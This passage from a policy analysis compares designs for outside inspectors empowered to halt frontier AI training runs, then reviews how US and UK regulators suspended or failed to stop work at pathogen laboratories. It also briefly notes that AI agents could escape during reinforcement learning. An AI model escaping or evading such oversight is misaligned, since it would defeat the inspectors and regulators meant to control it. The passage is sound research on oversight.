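Other designs give the power to stop a run to a government, the industry as a whole, private firms or an international organisation. Most exist only in outline, so several entries in the table describe the most natural version of a design rather than terms anyone has agreed.

| Inspector | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
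| Embedded evaluator, as now | Developer | No settled system | Developer, by ending the arrangement | Evaluator can publish, subject to redactions |
| Supervisor (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | Independent body, presumably | Pooled fund | Independent body | Breach of contract, or withdrawal from the scheme |
| State inspector | Government agency | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Agency | Fines or a court order |
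| Joint auditor | Participating developers together | The same developers | A majority of them | The others may resume their own runs |
| Licensed private regulator | Developer, from a government list | Developer | Developer, by switching; government, by withdrawing the licence | Government penalises the developer |
| International inspectorate | Member states | Member states | Its governing board | Inspectors report to the member states, which may impose sanctions |

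State inspectors are the easiest to imagine, because governments already send them into other industries. Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power, banking, food and drug manufacturing and meat production as examples. A law could let inspectors enter any developer training above a compute threshold and pause the run. The developer could not sack them or legally refuse them. The threshold would determine only which runs they could inspect, so the law would also have to specify what would trigger a halt. It might also have to count reinforcement learning separately, since agents could escape during that stage even if it used less compute than others.

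Amodei's November proposals come close to this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that embedded evaluators would have mandatory access and the government could block training. Any such decision would go through "a well-defined administrative process", to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. This is a sensible protection against abuse, but the process could easily last longer than a training run, so an inspector would need the power to pause the run for a few days while it began. The politics are also unpromising. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed.

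A joint auditor deals more directly with the fear of losing ground to competitors. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a version in 2023 called "coordinated pausing". One auditor tests models from several developers, which have all agreed to pause related work if any model fails. The developer whose model fails loses no ground to the others in the scheme, so it has less reason to dispute or hide the result. The failure also gives the other developers a safety reason to pause, because companies using similar methods may be only weeks away from the same dangerous capability.

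Stopping every developer when any one fails a test would cause more needless halts. If four developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly failing, and the errors are independent, there is about a 19% chance that at least one fails and stops all four. Each company would face nearly four times as many false alarms as it would alone. Developers could also exploit the rule, since one that was far behind might not mind failing a test that also stopped the leader. An agreement among competitors to stop work together could also break competition law. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

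Regulatory markets would fund inspection commercially by requiring developers to buy oversight from private firms that a government licensed and supervised. These firms could afford scarce experts more easily than a government department could. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a scientific panel set up by the United Nations includes regulatory markets among its options. Amodei's proposals are similar in that government-licensed organisations could carry out the mandatory tests.

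The developer would be the regulator's customer, so a regulator that halted a billion-dollar run could expect to lose the contract, and its rivals would notice why. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and both firms collapsed. A government could prevent developers from choosing lenient regulators by assigning one to each developer and collecting the fees itself. This would be much like the pooled fund, except that the government could punish refusal.

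Only an international inspectorate could reach developers in rival countries. There is some precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear material around the world. But its inspectors verify and report, and they cannot make a government comply. North Korea expelled them in 2002. An AI inspectorate would probably work similarly, confirming that a run had stopped while national governments kept the power to stop it. This would be harder than counting missiles, because a developer can copy a model's weights to another building. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely.

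### Relying on the company for evidence

These inspectors would all depend on the developer for most of their information. In the six days at OpenAI, for example, the investigators could not question the model they were there to investigate. A developer that fears a halt has even more reason to withhold information than one that fears a bad report. Embedded evaluators currently have some goodwill because they can't do much harm, and they might lose part of it if they gained the power to stop a run.

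Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The developer would also have to grant any other request for access or explain its specific reason for refusing. They also want assessment to be continuous, so that evaluators know the systems before an incident occurs. Rosenbacke and colleagues would record and publish every limit on access. They admit that these rules only reduce the dependence and make it easier to see.

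The power to stop a run might help more than either set of rules. Under the present arrangements, a developer that refuses access risks only criticism in a report. If a contract let the supervisor pause a run whenever the developer missed a deadline for handing over essential evidence, the developer would lose training time by withholding it. The parties would have to define "essential" in advance, or a dispute over minor documents could halt a run.

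Inspectors who depend on a company for access can still find problems. In METR's first pilot, one outsider with three weeks and partial access found weaknesses that the company had missed in its own systems.

### A small pool of experts

Few people can judge a half-trained frontier model, and many of them know each other. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

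The last of these criticisms is the most damaging, because a supervisor with secure authority could hire more people, while even a large, independent staff without authority could only write reports. The criticism about social ties is harder to dismiss than the one about staff size. People who trained together and read the same research may find the same things reassuring, even without bribery or favouritism, and then a second check adds little to the first. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any blind spot it has could affect both inspections.

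Companies can also hire or buy their inspectors. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but an offer of that size could change how another firm treated a company that might buy it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, declared interests and a cooling-off period before a supervisor can work for a developer. OpenAI's pilot also has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling off. Cooling-off rules could shrink an already small pool of inspectors, because an expert who cannot work for a developer afterwards may decline to inspect one. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends using several organisations with different expertise, free to publish their disagreements. That would expose some shared assumptions, especially if one of the organisations came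 from outside the AI safety community. Its staff would take longer to train but might ask questions that insiders no longer ask.

### Developers that never sign

A contract binds only those who sign it. A developer could refuse to join, or leave later if a halt threatened years of work. It could also restructure or move the work to a country the contract did not cover. In November Amodei argued more broadly against relying on voluntary schemes, saying that "the defection of one company" would be enough to put the public at risk, even if all the others behaved safely.

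Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the stops on training would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed, as a treaty does after enough countries ratify it, so no developer would have to accept a disadvantage alone. They add that investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers could make supervision a condition of doing business. Cloud providers would matter most, because a developer that rents its computing power cannot train without them. But the largest developers increasingly own data centres, and some cloud providers are frontier developers themselves.

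The contract could also make leaving harder. It might require a year's notice, which is longer than most runs last, and keep any halt already ordered in force after a developer withdraws. A court could then enforce the halt against a company that regretted signing. These terms would not bind developers that had never signed, and stricter terms would lead fewer developers to sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that binding unwilling developers will require a statute with licences and sanctions. They see the contract as a way for inspectors to gain experience while legislators write one.

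## How often have pathogen-lab overseers refused or suspended work?

No outside inspector has yet stopped a frontier training run, but there is a record of how regulators have used such power over laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. American regulators have been able to suspend these laboratories' work since 2003 and have published yearly figures from 2015 onwards. They suspended eight organisations between 2015 and 2017, when fewer than 300 held registrations, and none from 2022 to 2024. They refused work more often, turning down ten of the 14 specially restricted experiments they ruled on from 2015 to 2017.

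### Who can refuse an experiment and who can stop one

An American scientist who wants to work with a dangerous pathogen may need permission from several overseers. An institutional biosafety committee at the scientist's university or company reviews certain experiments. Institutions that receive money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for work with engineered genetic material must have such a committee, with at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The committee can refuse an experiment or withdraw its approval, but it has no authority beyond its institution.

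NIH, the largest public funder of medical research, can refuse a grant, attach conditions to it or suspend it. It has little control over work that someone else pays for.

The Federal Select Agent Program decides whether an organisation may hold select agents. These are pathogens and toxins that the law lists as severe threats, such as the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's inspection service run the programme together. Congress created it through a 2002 law, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, as a member recalled at a later hearing.

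To register, an organisation tells the programme which agents it wants, who will handle them, in which rooms and for what work. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which lasts three years. The organisation then needs permission for most changes to these plans. In 2024 the programme approved 960 amendments, and 551 of them altered the aims or details of work it had already approved. The programme also inspects laboratories, sometimes without warning, and can suspend or revoke their registrations.

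The programme can therefore both approve work and stop it. Its record shows how often one body has stopped work that it had itself allowed, but not whether a separate body would have stopped more, because no separate body has had the power to suspend a registration. The programme shares power only over fines. It can recommend a fine, but the health department's inspector general decides whether to pursue cases that come from CDC, and cases from the agriculture side go to another branch of the same inspection service.

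### From a required correction to a revoked registration

The regulations let the Federal Select Agent Program suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration if the laboratory does not meet their requirements, or if doing so is necessary to protect public health and safety. Read literally, they allow this for almost any breach, but in practice the programme has set itself a stricter test. *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, its guide for laboratories, reserves suspension for breaches that present an "imminent danger". The programme's 2024 report requires only a danger. A laboratory with untrained staff and unreliable records might present a danger for months before that danger became imminent.

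The guide sets out several steps below suspension.

| Step | What leads to it | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Required correction | Any breach that inspectors find | It continues while the laboratory fixes the fault |
| Increased monitoring | Certain breaches, or a history of repeated ones | It continues, perhaps with extra inspections |
| Corrective action plan | Many or repeated breaches that point to a systemic failure | It continues, with deadlines and progress reports |
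| Immediate action | A danger that the laboratory can remove by stopping or changing one activity | Work may stop with one agent, in one area or under one researcher |
| Suspension | Imminent danger | All work with select agents stops, but the laboratory may store them securely |
| Revocation | A laboratory that is unwilling or unable to comply, and so a threat | The registration ends |

Immediate action deals with faults that inspectors can isolate, such as a broken steriliser or a high-containment room that does not draw air inwards. Because it may close only one room, it disrupts the laboratory much less than a full suspension, and inspectors can presumably order it on a narrower finding.

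The corrective action plan is voluntary, but a laboratory that declines one has 30 days to fix every problem. If it fails, the programme can suspend or revoke its registration. Every laboratory that was offered a plan in 2016 accepted. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's 2017 report, a plan typically takes six to nine months, though one that began in 2020 was still running at the start of 2024. Work with select agents can continue during a plan.

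CDC's internal review, *Division of Select Agents and Toxins* (October 2015), concluded that the programme's enforcement options were limited and hard to match to the seriousness of a finding. Negotiated plans settled most violations. The review recommended scoring findings by severity and taking stronger action on the riskiest, and the guide's three grades (low, moderate and serious) follow that advice.

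Officials still have a good deal of discretion in choosing between the steps. In 2016 the programme suspended one organisation for failing to maintain its system for sterilising liquid waste. In the same year, repeated incidents with such a system were among the faults that led to corrective action plans. The suspended laboratory's fault may well have been more dangerous, but the published descriptions are too short for an outsider to tell.

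### The yearly count

The Federal Select Agent Program (2016) published its first annual report after the three reviews had called for more openness. The table gives the programme's figures for most years since then. "Referrals" are cases sent to other officials for investigation and possible fines, and dashes mark missing figures.

| Year | Registered at year end | Inspections | New corrective action plans | New suspensions | Revocations | Referrals |
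|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 291 | 216 | 6 | 3 | None reported | 4 |
| 2016 | 276 | 181 | 5 | 3 | None reported | 3 |
| 2017 | 263 | 169 | 1 | 2 | None reported | 7 |
| 2018 | Between 233 and 263 | – | 1 | 5, all partial | – | 4 |
| 2022 | 234 | 197 | 0 | 0 | None reported | 0 |
| 2023 | 226 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 230 | 196 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | – | About 169 | – | – | – | – |

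The table shows no full suspensions in 2018, but the Federal Select Agent Program's summary for that year lists five organisations newly under partial suspension, about 2% of those registered. That is a larger share than the programme suspended in any other year in the table, though each order covered only part of an organisation's work.

The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 inspection reports in 2025, according to its summary of them. Seven covered inspections from 2024, and 12 inspections from 2025 still awaited a report, so the programme carried out about 169 inspections that year. Two organisations received findings that required immediate action. The programme worked with limited staff for 43 days that autumn because Congress had not passed its funding, so the fall in inspections is weak evidence about the laboratories.

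The six years with full figures cover 1,520 laboratory-years, counting each registered organisation as one laboratory even if it runs several. There were eight suspensions and one revocation in those years, or about one for every 170 laboratory-years. At that rate, a laboratory registered for 20 years would have about an 11% chance of having its registration suspended or revoked at least once.

Suspensions became much rarer over the period this average covers. From 2015 to 2017 the programme suspended one organisation for every 104 laboratory-years. From 2022 to 2024 it suspended none in 690 laboratory-years. At the earlier rate, it would have suspended between six and seven on average, and the chance of none would have been about one in 770. Even if the 2023 revocation counts as a suspension, the chance of one or fewer would have been only about 1%, so either the laboratories or the programme's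 treatment of them had changed.

There are no annual reports for the years before 2015. In a 2017 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about ten suspensions and revocations combined by 2016. If that count covers the same events as the annual reports, six of the ten were in 2015 and 2016, which leaves about four for the previous 12 years. If an average of 300 organisations held registrations in those years, the programme would have stopped one for every 900 laboratory-years, and the rate in 2015 and 2016 would have been nearly ten times as high.

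The increase came when Congress was paying attention to the programme. In May 2015 the Department of Defense acknowledged that one of its laboratories had mistakenly shipped live anthrax, and a congressional hearing on the programme followed in July. The failures that came to light that year must explain part of the increase. But laboratories are unlikely to have suddenly become ten times as dangerous, so the programme had probably also become more willing to act.

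### How often approvers said no

The programme's clearest refusals concern restricted experiments, which nobody may begin without its written approval. In the years covered here, these were mainly experiments that would make a select agent resistant to a drug or that involved genes for extremely lethal toxins, in practice botulinum toxin. Drug-resistance experiments are restricted when the agent is not known to acquire the resistance naturally and the resistance could make the disease harder to control. A committee of experts from several federal departments advises on each request, and a director at CDC or the Department of Agriculture decides.

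| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Undecided at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2017 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In these four years the programme refused ten of the 16 requests it decided. The outcome depended almost entirely on the kind of experiment. The programme refused all nine decided requests involving drug resistance and approved six of the seven involving botulinum toxin. In the seventh, an organisation had asked for blanket approval of toxin experiments, which the programme would not give without details of each one. The two approvals in 2024 were both for toxin experiments, so they don't show that the programme had become more lenient.

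The refusal and suspension rates count different things, so they don't show that regulators refuse most dangerous work and hardly ever stop any. Restricted experiments are a tiny group that the regulations define as especially hazardous. In 2015, 2016 and 2017, scientists submitted another 66 requests that turned out not to need approval as restricted experiments. A few applicants may also account for most of the refusals, since all three requests refused in 2016 came from one academic institution.

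A suspension rate, by contrast, covers every registered organisation, including the well-run ones. A closer match would be organisations where inspectors had found serious and systemic faults. From 2015 to 2017 the programme started 12 corrective action plans and ordered eight suspensions. If these were 20 separate cases, it stopped work in 40% of them. At least one organisation probably appears twice, because one of those suspended in 2017 had failed to keep up the improvements promised in its plan. In those years the programme was not especially reluctant to suspend laboratories once it had found serious faults.

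The Federal Select Agent Program seldom refuses applications for new registrations, but they can take years. Its 2023 report lists 15 applications under consideration and none approved. There were again 15 in 2024, and the programme approved seven, applicants withdrew two, and six were still pending at the end of the year. Neither year's figures include a refusal. Two of the 2024 applications, including one of those withdrawn, dated from 2019, so those applicants had been unable to start work for five years.

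The programme also denied 18 people access to select agents in 2024, while approving 4,210 new and returning staff (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded. Officials have almost no discretion in these cases, because a statute lists the grounds for denial, such as a serious criminal conviction, and the FBI checks the records. The yearly number of denials has stayed between 10 and 30 since 2015, including years when suspensions fell from three to none, perhaps because denials did not require officials to judge how dangerous anything was.

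There seems to be no national count of how often biosafety committees refuse proposals. Such a count would be hard to interpret, because a committee with doubts can send a proposal back for changes until it is acceptable, and a scientist who expects a refusal may never submit the proposal. Since June 2025 NIH has required institutions to publish the minutes of their committees' meetings, so someone could now compile a count, but it would miss changes that scientists agreed with the committee's staff beforehand.

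### Two pauses in funding

The largest stops in this field came through control of funding. In October 2014 the White House announced that, while it assessed the risks, the government would fund no new experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air among mammals. Such work is usually called gain-of-function research. For research it was already funding, the government relied mostly on persuasion, asking scientists to pause voluntarily.

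NIH counted 21 projects affected by the pause and exempted ten of them before it ended, five on influenza and five on MERS. This suggests that the original definition covered research the government did not want to stop, that NIH found it hard to hold up projects it had chosen to fund, or both. The MERS research included developing animal models for testing treatments, which had an obvious public benefit.

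NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department adopted a new review for experiments that might create or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", a dangerous pathogen that someone has made more transmissible or more harmful. Before funding such an experiment, an agency had to send it to a department committee. By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects and refused none outright. That is a very small sample, and the committee could refuse only the projects that funding agencies decided to send it.

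A broader policy followed in May 2024. It applied to every federal agency that funds such research, covered more pathogens and kinds of experiment, and made scientists and their institutions responsible for identifying risky proposals before a federal agency reviewed them. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

On 5 May 2025, one day earlier, President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Agencies were to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was complete. Agency heads could make exceptions but had to report each one to the science office for review. By that summer, NIH had reportedly identified more than 40 projects that might be covered. The definition was much wider than in 2014 because it was not limited to three kinds of virus and included making any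 pathogen resistant to treatment.

The order also called for the new policy to have a clear scope, more independent oversight from above, audits and stronger enforcement. Under the order's terms for future grants, an institution that broke the rules could immediately lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. That would be a far heavier penalty for a university than a partial suspension of one laboratory. The pause was tied to the new policy, so it grew longer when the science office missed its September 2025 deadline.

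The programme suspends a laboratory because inspectors have found something wrong there, whereas the White House paused a whole class of research regardless of how well each laboratory was run. The White House could therefore stop dozens of projects without proving that any one of them was unsafe.

The pauses are also the closest this record comes to a division of powers. The White House ordered them without having reviewed the grants, which NIH had approved. It was willing to stop more work at once than the programme had stopped in its whole history. This fits the argument that people find it easier to reverse someone else's decision than their own. It is weak evidence, though, because the White House is NIH's superior and had political reasons of its own, so it is not comparable to an independent inspector.

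### Why a low count is hard to interpret

If one laboratory in 1,000 developed a fault each year that deserved a suspension, and the regulator found and acted on every one, there would be an even chance of no suspensions in the 690 laboratory-years from 2022 to 2024. The expected number of suspensions would be the same if one laboratory in 100 developed such a fault each year and the regulator acted on only a tenth of them. The count alone therefore can't distinguish a safe industry with a strict regulator from a more dangerous one with a timid regulator, so other evidence is needed.

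Some of that evidence supports good compliance. Suspensions disappeared while inspections became more frequent, rising from about 0.68 per laboratory-year in 2015 to 2017 to 0.86 in 2022 to 2024. According to the programme's 2024 report, select-agent work in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and made nobody in the general public ill since 2003. This good record shows that accidents stayed small, but it doesn't establish that every laboratory followed the rules.

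Other figures suggest a smaller improvement. Organisations must report every release, meaning an incident that exposes a worker or lets an agent escape its main containment. Registered organisations reported 108 releases in 2017 and 83 in 2024, or 0.41 and 0.36 per organisation. The rate per organisation fell by about 12%, while suspensions fell to zero. Release reports are an imperfect measure, since a conscientious laboratory may report more releases than a careless one, but they show no sign of a large improvement in safety.

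The weakest laboratories may also have left the programme. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations gave up their registrations. Most of them probably no longer needed select agents, and some switched to harmless substitutes. But the programme published no reason for ten of the 27 departures in 2015. In 2017 one organisation withdrew while suspended, and another after investigators confirmed a complaint about its biosafety. Neither departure counts as a revocation, so the table understates how often enforcement ended a laboratory's work.

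Corrective action plans, a milder step, do not seem to have replaced suspensions, because they became rarer too, falling from 12 new plans in 2015 to 2017 to one in 2022 to 2024. Partial suspensions are a more likely substitute. The programme imposed five in 2018, a year without a full suspension, which looks like a deliberate move towards narrower orders. Nothing similar appears in the figures for 2022, when the Federal Select Agent Program's summary lists no suspended registrations. However, the annual totals may not always count orders for immediate action as suspensions, even when they close a room. There were two such orders in 2025, and the table could be missing some stops of this kind.

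Reluctance to act is the hardest explanation to test. The cluster of suspensions in 2015 and 2016 suggests that outside pressure made a difference. No laboratory appealed against a suspension from 2015 to 2017, as one would expect if officials suspended only when the case was indisputable. Officials have reason to be cautious, because closing some laboratories could endanger patients. Nearly a third of registered organisations belong to state or local governments, and many of these diagnose diseases for local hospitals.

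However, two of the six organisations the programme suspended in 2015 and 2016 belonged to the federal government, which ran only 15% of those registered. Six cases are too few to prove that the programme treated federal laboratories more strictly than others, but they suggest that it is willing to stop work in another part of the government. In 2023 it suspended nobody but revoked a registration, which is the most severe action it can take.

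A better test would compare the number of stops with the number of dangerous faults, but nobody has a full count of the faults. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that it was not known how many times between 2003 and 2015 laboratories had treated a pathogen as harmless without having killed it completely. It was therefore impossible to say what share of these incidents, which are among the best-known hazards in the field, had led to a suspension.

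The programme could close part of this gap, because its inspectors already grade their findings. If it published how many findings were serious each year and how many of those led to a partial or full stop, a fall in suspensions would be much easier to explain. But the same officials would still grade the findings and choose the response, so a lenient regulator could make both numbers look good. An outside reviewer could check for this by grading a sample of the inspection reports without knowing how the programme had responded.

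## Why did stopping powers fail at pathogen labs?

In the best-documented failures at pathogen laboratories, someone had the authority to stop the work but did not use it in time. At Texas A&M University, the regulator did not know anything was wrong. At Pirbright in England, the regulator knew for years that live virus was probably entering the drains but let the work continue. Four US government laboratories had other problems, though one of those cases is mostly a success.

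All six cases drew attention because something had gone wrong. They can show how a power to stop work fails, but not how often, because they leave out the laboratories where an inspector found a fault early and nobody outside heard about it.

### Texas A&M and the infection nobody reported

On 9 February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M helped with an experiment that turned Brucella bacteria into an airborne mist. Brucella causes a flu-like illness that can spread to the nervous system. The researcher had long experience with tuberculosis but was neither trained nor authorised to handle Brucella, and the university had no permission to make it airborne. The bacteria entered through her eyes as she cleaned the equipment, because her protective glasses did not fit tightly.

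CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and recorded 47 breaches, but none of the violations that later came to light. *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, GAO's October 2007 testimony to Congress, accepts that the inspectors could not have known about the infection, because the researcher did not fall ill for another month. They might, however, have discovered the unauthorised experiment.

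A state laboratory confirmed the diagnosis on 16 April 2006. Federal rules required the university, which now knew of the infection, to tell CDC immediately, but it told nobody. When GAO's staff visited that November and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent, all the key officials who knew about the infection were present, and none mentioned it.

The Sunshine Project, a non-profit that monitored biodefence research, found the case by chance in documents it had obtained under freedom of information law. Under pressure from the group, the university finally reported the infection in April 2007. On 20 April CDC stopped all work with Brucella in the affected laboratory and all campus experiments that made select agents airborne. Its investigators then found that vials and animals were missing, and that blood tests suggested other workers had been exposed to the bacterium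 that causes Q fever. On 30 June CDC extended the order to all work with select agents at the university. A CDC spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad suspension, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*.

CDC issued the first order 435 days after the infection and just over a year after the diagnosis. It acted less than three weeks after hearing from the university, so unwillingness to act did not cause the delay.

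The threat of a halt may even have discouraged reporting. GAO's testimony lists bad publicity and the possible suspension of research among the reasons that institutions hide accidents. The university also disputed what it had to report. It first reported workers whose blood showed signs of Q fever, then decided that an exposure counted only if symptoms followed and stopped reporting workers without symptoms. CDC disagreed, but it had not clearly defined "exposure" and was still drafting guidance.

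CDC would decide whether research could restart, and it planned to inspect again first. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reports that by February 2008 the university was eager enough to resume that its new president offered to pay a $1 million fine. According to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*, most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000, and the university had proposed paying $10,000 the previous September. The lost research time evidently put far more pressure on the university than the usual fine would have.

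*Select Agents and Toxins*, a list of settlements kept by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), includes an allegation that the official responsible for compliance had not ensured that the university corrected problems found at annual inspections.

### Pirbright and the drains

Two organisations at Pirbright worked with live foot-and-mouth virus, which seldom harms people but can ruin livestock farmers. The Institute for Animal Health, a largely government-funded laboratory, used small amounts for research. Merial, a private company, grew the virus in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine. Both sent chemically treated waste through old shared drains to a final treatment plant. The chemicals probably did not kill all of Merial's virus, so the pipes had to contain whatever survived.

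The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) licensed and inspected both organisations and was also the institute's largest customer. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) puts Defra's share of the funding for the institute's work at Pirbright at about 65%. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008) puts Defra's share of the institute's expected income for 2007–08 at 43%. Even at the lower figure, it would have been awkward for Defra to close the laboratory, which it also relied on to diagnose outbreaks.

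The Defra official who regulated the site told Anderson he had known that live virus was probably entering the drains, but had trusted the final treatment plant to kill it. That plant's heat treatment had been out of service since 2003, and the chemical "stop-gap" that replaced it was still in use four years later. In 2004 Merial asked Defra for its views on a plan to replace some of the pipes, and a Defra official replied that the specification was beyond their competence to judge. The institute, Merial and Defra discussed replacing the pipes for years, but nobody provided the money. Anderson found that Defra had come to accept the danger as a "tacit risk" without formally referring it to more senior people.

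Foot-and-mouth disease broke out on a nearby farm in August 2007. Investigators concluded that the virus had most likely leaked from the drains into the soil and left the laboratory site on vehicles, though they could not prove it. The disease reached eight sites, and the authorities slaughtered 2,160 animals. Early estimates put the cost above £100 million.

Merial voluntarily stopped using live virus on 4 August, the day after tests confirmed the disease, and soon lost its licence. The institute kept working because the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, saw no reason for it to stop if it followed strict precautions. Merial's halt came about three years after the letters about the drains.

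Callaghan (2007), in *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens*, asked whether an independent regulator with the right expertise would have acted differently on those letters. He concluded that it would at least have checked that the drains worked, and would have considered taking action. He had the benefit of hindsight, but it is reasonable to expect a regulator to check the drains after reading a letter about replacing them.

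### Four laboratories of the US government

CDC helps run the Federal Select Agent Program and also has laboratories registered with it. In May 2014, Department of Agriculture researchers told a CDC influenza laboratory that a sample it had sent them contained a deadly strain of bird flu. The laboratory did not tell CDC's senior managers until July. In June, another CDC laboratory discovered that it had passed on anthrax samples without making sure the bacteria were dead, possibly exposing dozens of staff. CDC announced on 11 July that it had stopped shipping high-hazard material, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. CDC ordered this halt itself and decided when each of its laboratories could resume.

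The failure at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, lasted much longer. In May 2015 a private company found that anthrax from Dugway, supposedly killed before shipping, could still grow. Within days, the Department of Defense stopped its laboratories from sending out such material. By then, GAO reports, nearly 200 laboratories had received live anthrax over 12 years. Neither the Army nor the inspectors seem to have realised that the method of killing the bacteria was unreliable.

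The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had trouble with its waste water, as Pirbright did. A flood in May 2018 wrecked its steam sterilisation plant, and the institute switched to treating the water with chemicals. In June 2019 inspectors found mechanical faults in the new system and staff who were not following containment procedures. In July CDC ordered the institute to stop all work with select agents. It allowed some of the work to resume in November and the rest the following March. The Army reported that nothing dangerous had escaped.

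At both Pirbright and Fort Detrick, a laboratory had lost its heat treatment and was relying on chemicals. Defra tolerated this for four years, until an outbreak. CDC stopped the work about 14 months after the flood at Fort Detrick, although no harm was known to have occurred. CDC did not own, fund or depend on the Army's institute in the way that Defra depended on the one at Pirbright. The comparison proves little because the sites differed in other ways, but it fits the view that independent overseers are more willing to stop work.

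The last halt was also at Fort Detrick, where NIH stopped all research at its own Integrated Research Facility on 29 April 2025. It blamed problems among contract staff that had damaged the laboratory's safety culture, and gave no date for reopening. The laboratory's owner, rather than the regulator, ordered this halt, and it disclosed too little to show whether the halt came late.

| Case | Who could stop the work | Who first knew of the fault | Time before a halt | What stopped | Who decided on a restart |
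|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M, 2006–07 | University; federal programme | University | About a year after the diagnosis | Some work in April 2007, all select-agent work in June | CDC |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Merial; the institute; Defra | Merial and Defra | About three years after the letters on the drains | Merial's work with live virus | Environment secretary |
| CDC, 2014 | CDC's managers; federal programme | CDC's influenza laboratory, after a warning from outside | About seven weeks after the warning | Shipments of high-hazard material | CDC |
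| Dugway, 2015 | Department of Defense; federal programme | A private company that received a sample | Up to 12 years after the first live shipment, but days after the discovery | Shipments of supposedly dead anthrax | Department of Defense |
| Army institute, 2019 | Army; federal programme | The institute knew of the flood damage; inspectors found the later faults | About a month after the inspection | All select-agent work | CDC |
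| NIH facility, 2025 | NIH; federal programme | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | All research | NIH |

### Which explanations fit the cases?

Texas A&M, Pirbright, CDC and Dugway are the four clear failures. The table counts how many of them support each of five possible explanations.

| Possible cause | Failures that support it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| People who knew did not tell those who could order a halt | Texas A&M, CDC | 2 |
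| Inspections missed the fault | Texas A&M, Pirbright, Dugway; perhaps CDC | 3 or 4 |
| The overseer ran, funded or relied on the laboratory | Pirbright; partly CDC | 1 or 2 |
| The power was so blunt that the overseer held it back | Pirbright | 1 |
| Secrecy about sanctions delayed a halt | None | 0 |

The most widely supported explanation is that inspectors missed faults. Defra inspected Pirbright about once a year, but Anderson notes that the visits were not technical and did not test any part of the facilities. The inspectors suspected the pipes contained virus but never established whether the pipes leaked. At Dugway, the federal programme had to inspect before each renewal, every three years, so it must have had several chances to notice the problem.

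American inspectors often focused on theft rather than accidents, because the programme's main purpose was to keep terrorists from obtaining pathogens. They spent many hours counting vials and, according to GAO, checking that a "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another. Scientists whom GAO consulted thought the counting did little good, because a thief could take a trace from a vial and grow more without changing the count. No laboratory had reported a theft since 2003. Some of the same scientists suspected that the programme's failure to check whether laboratory procedures worked had contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015. The programme replied that checking procedures was the laboratories' job, but rules issued in January 2017 added requirements for testing methods of killing pathogens.

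Even a good inspection can lead to slow action. In 2016 more than a quarter of CDC's inspection reports missed the 30-day target, and the slowest took 224 working days. Inspectors can order an immediate stop, but a laboratory may not start fixing lesser faults until the report arrives.

The best explanation for the failure at Texas A&M is that people who knew about the problem did not report it. At CDC, the influenza laboratory delayed reporting, so senior managers did not find out for more than six weeks. Failure to report explains little at Pirbright, where the regulator already knew, or at Dugway, where nobody seems to have known. Reporting rules would have helped in two of the four cases, but in one of them, Texas A&M, the rule already existed and the university broke it.

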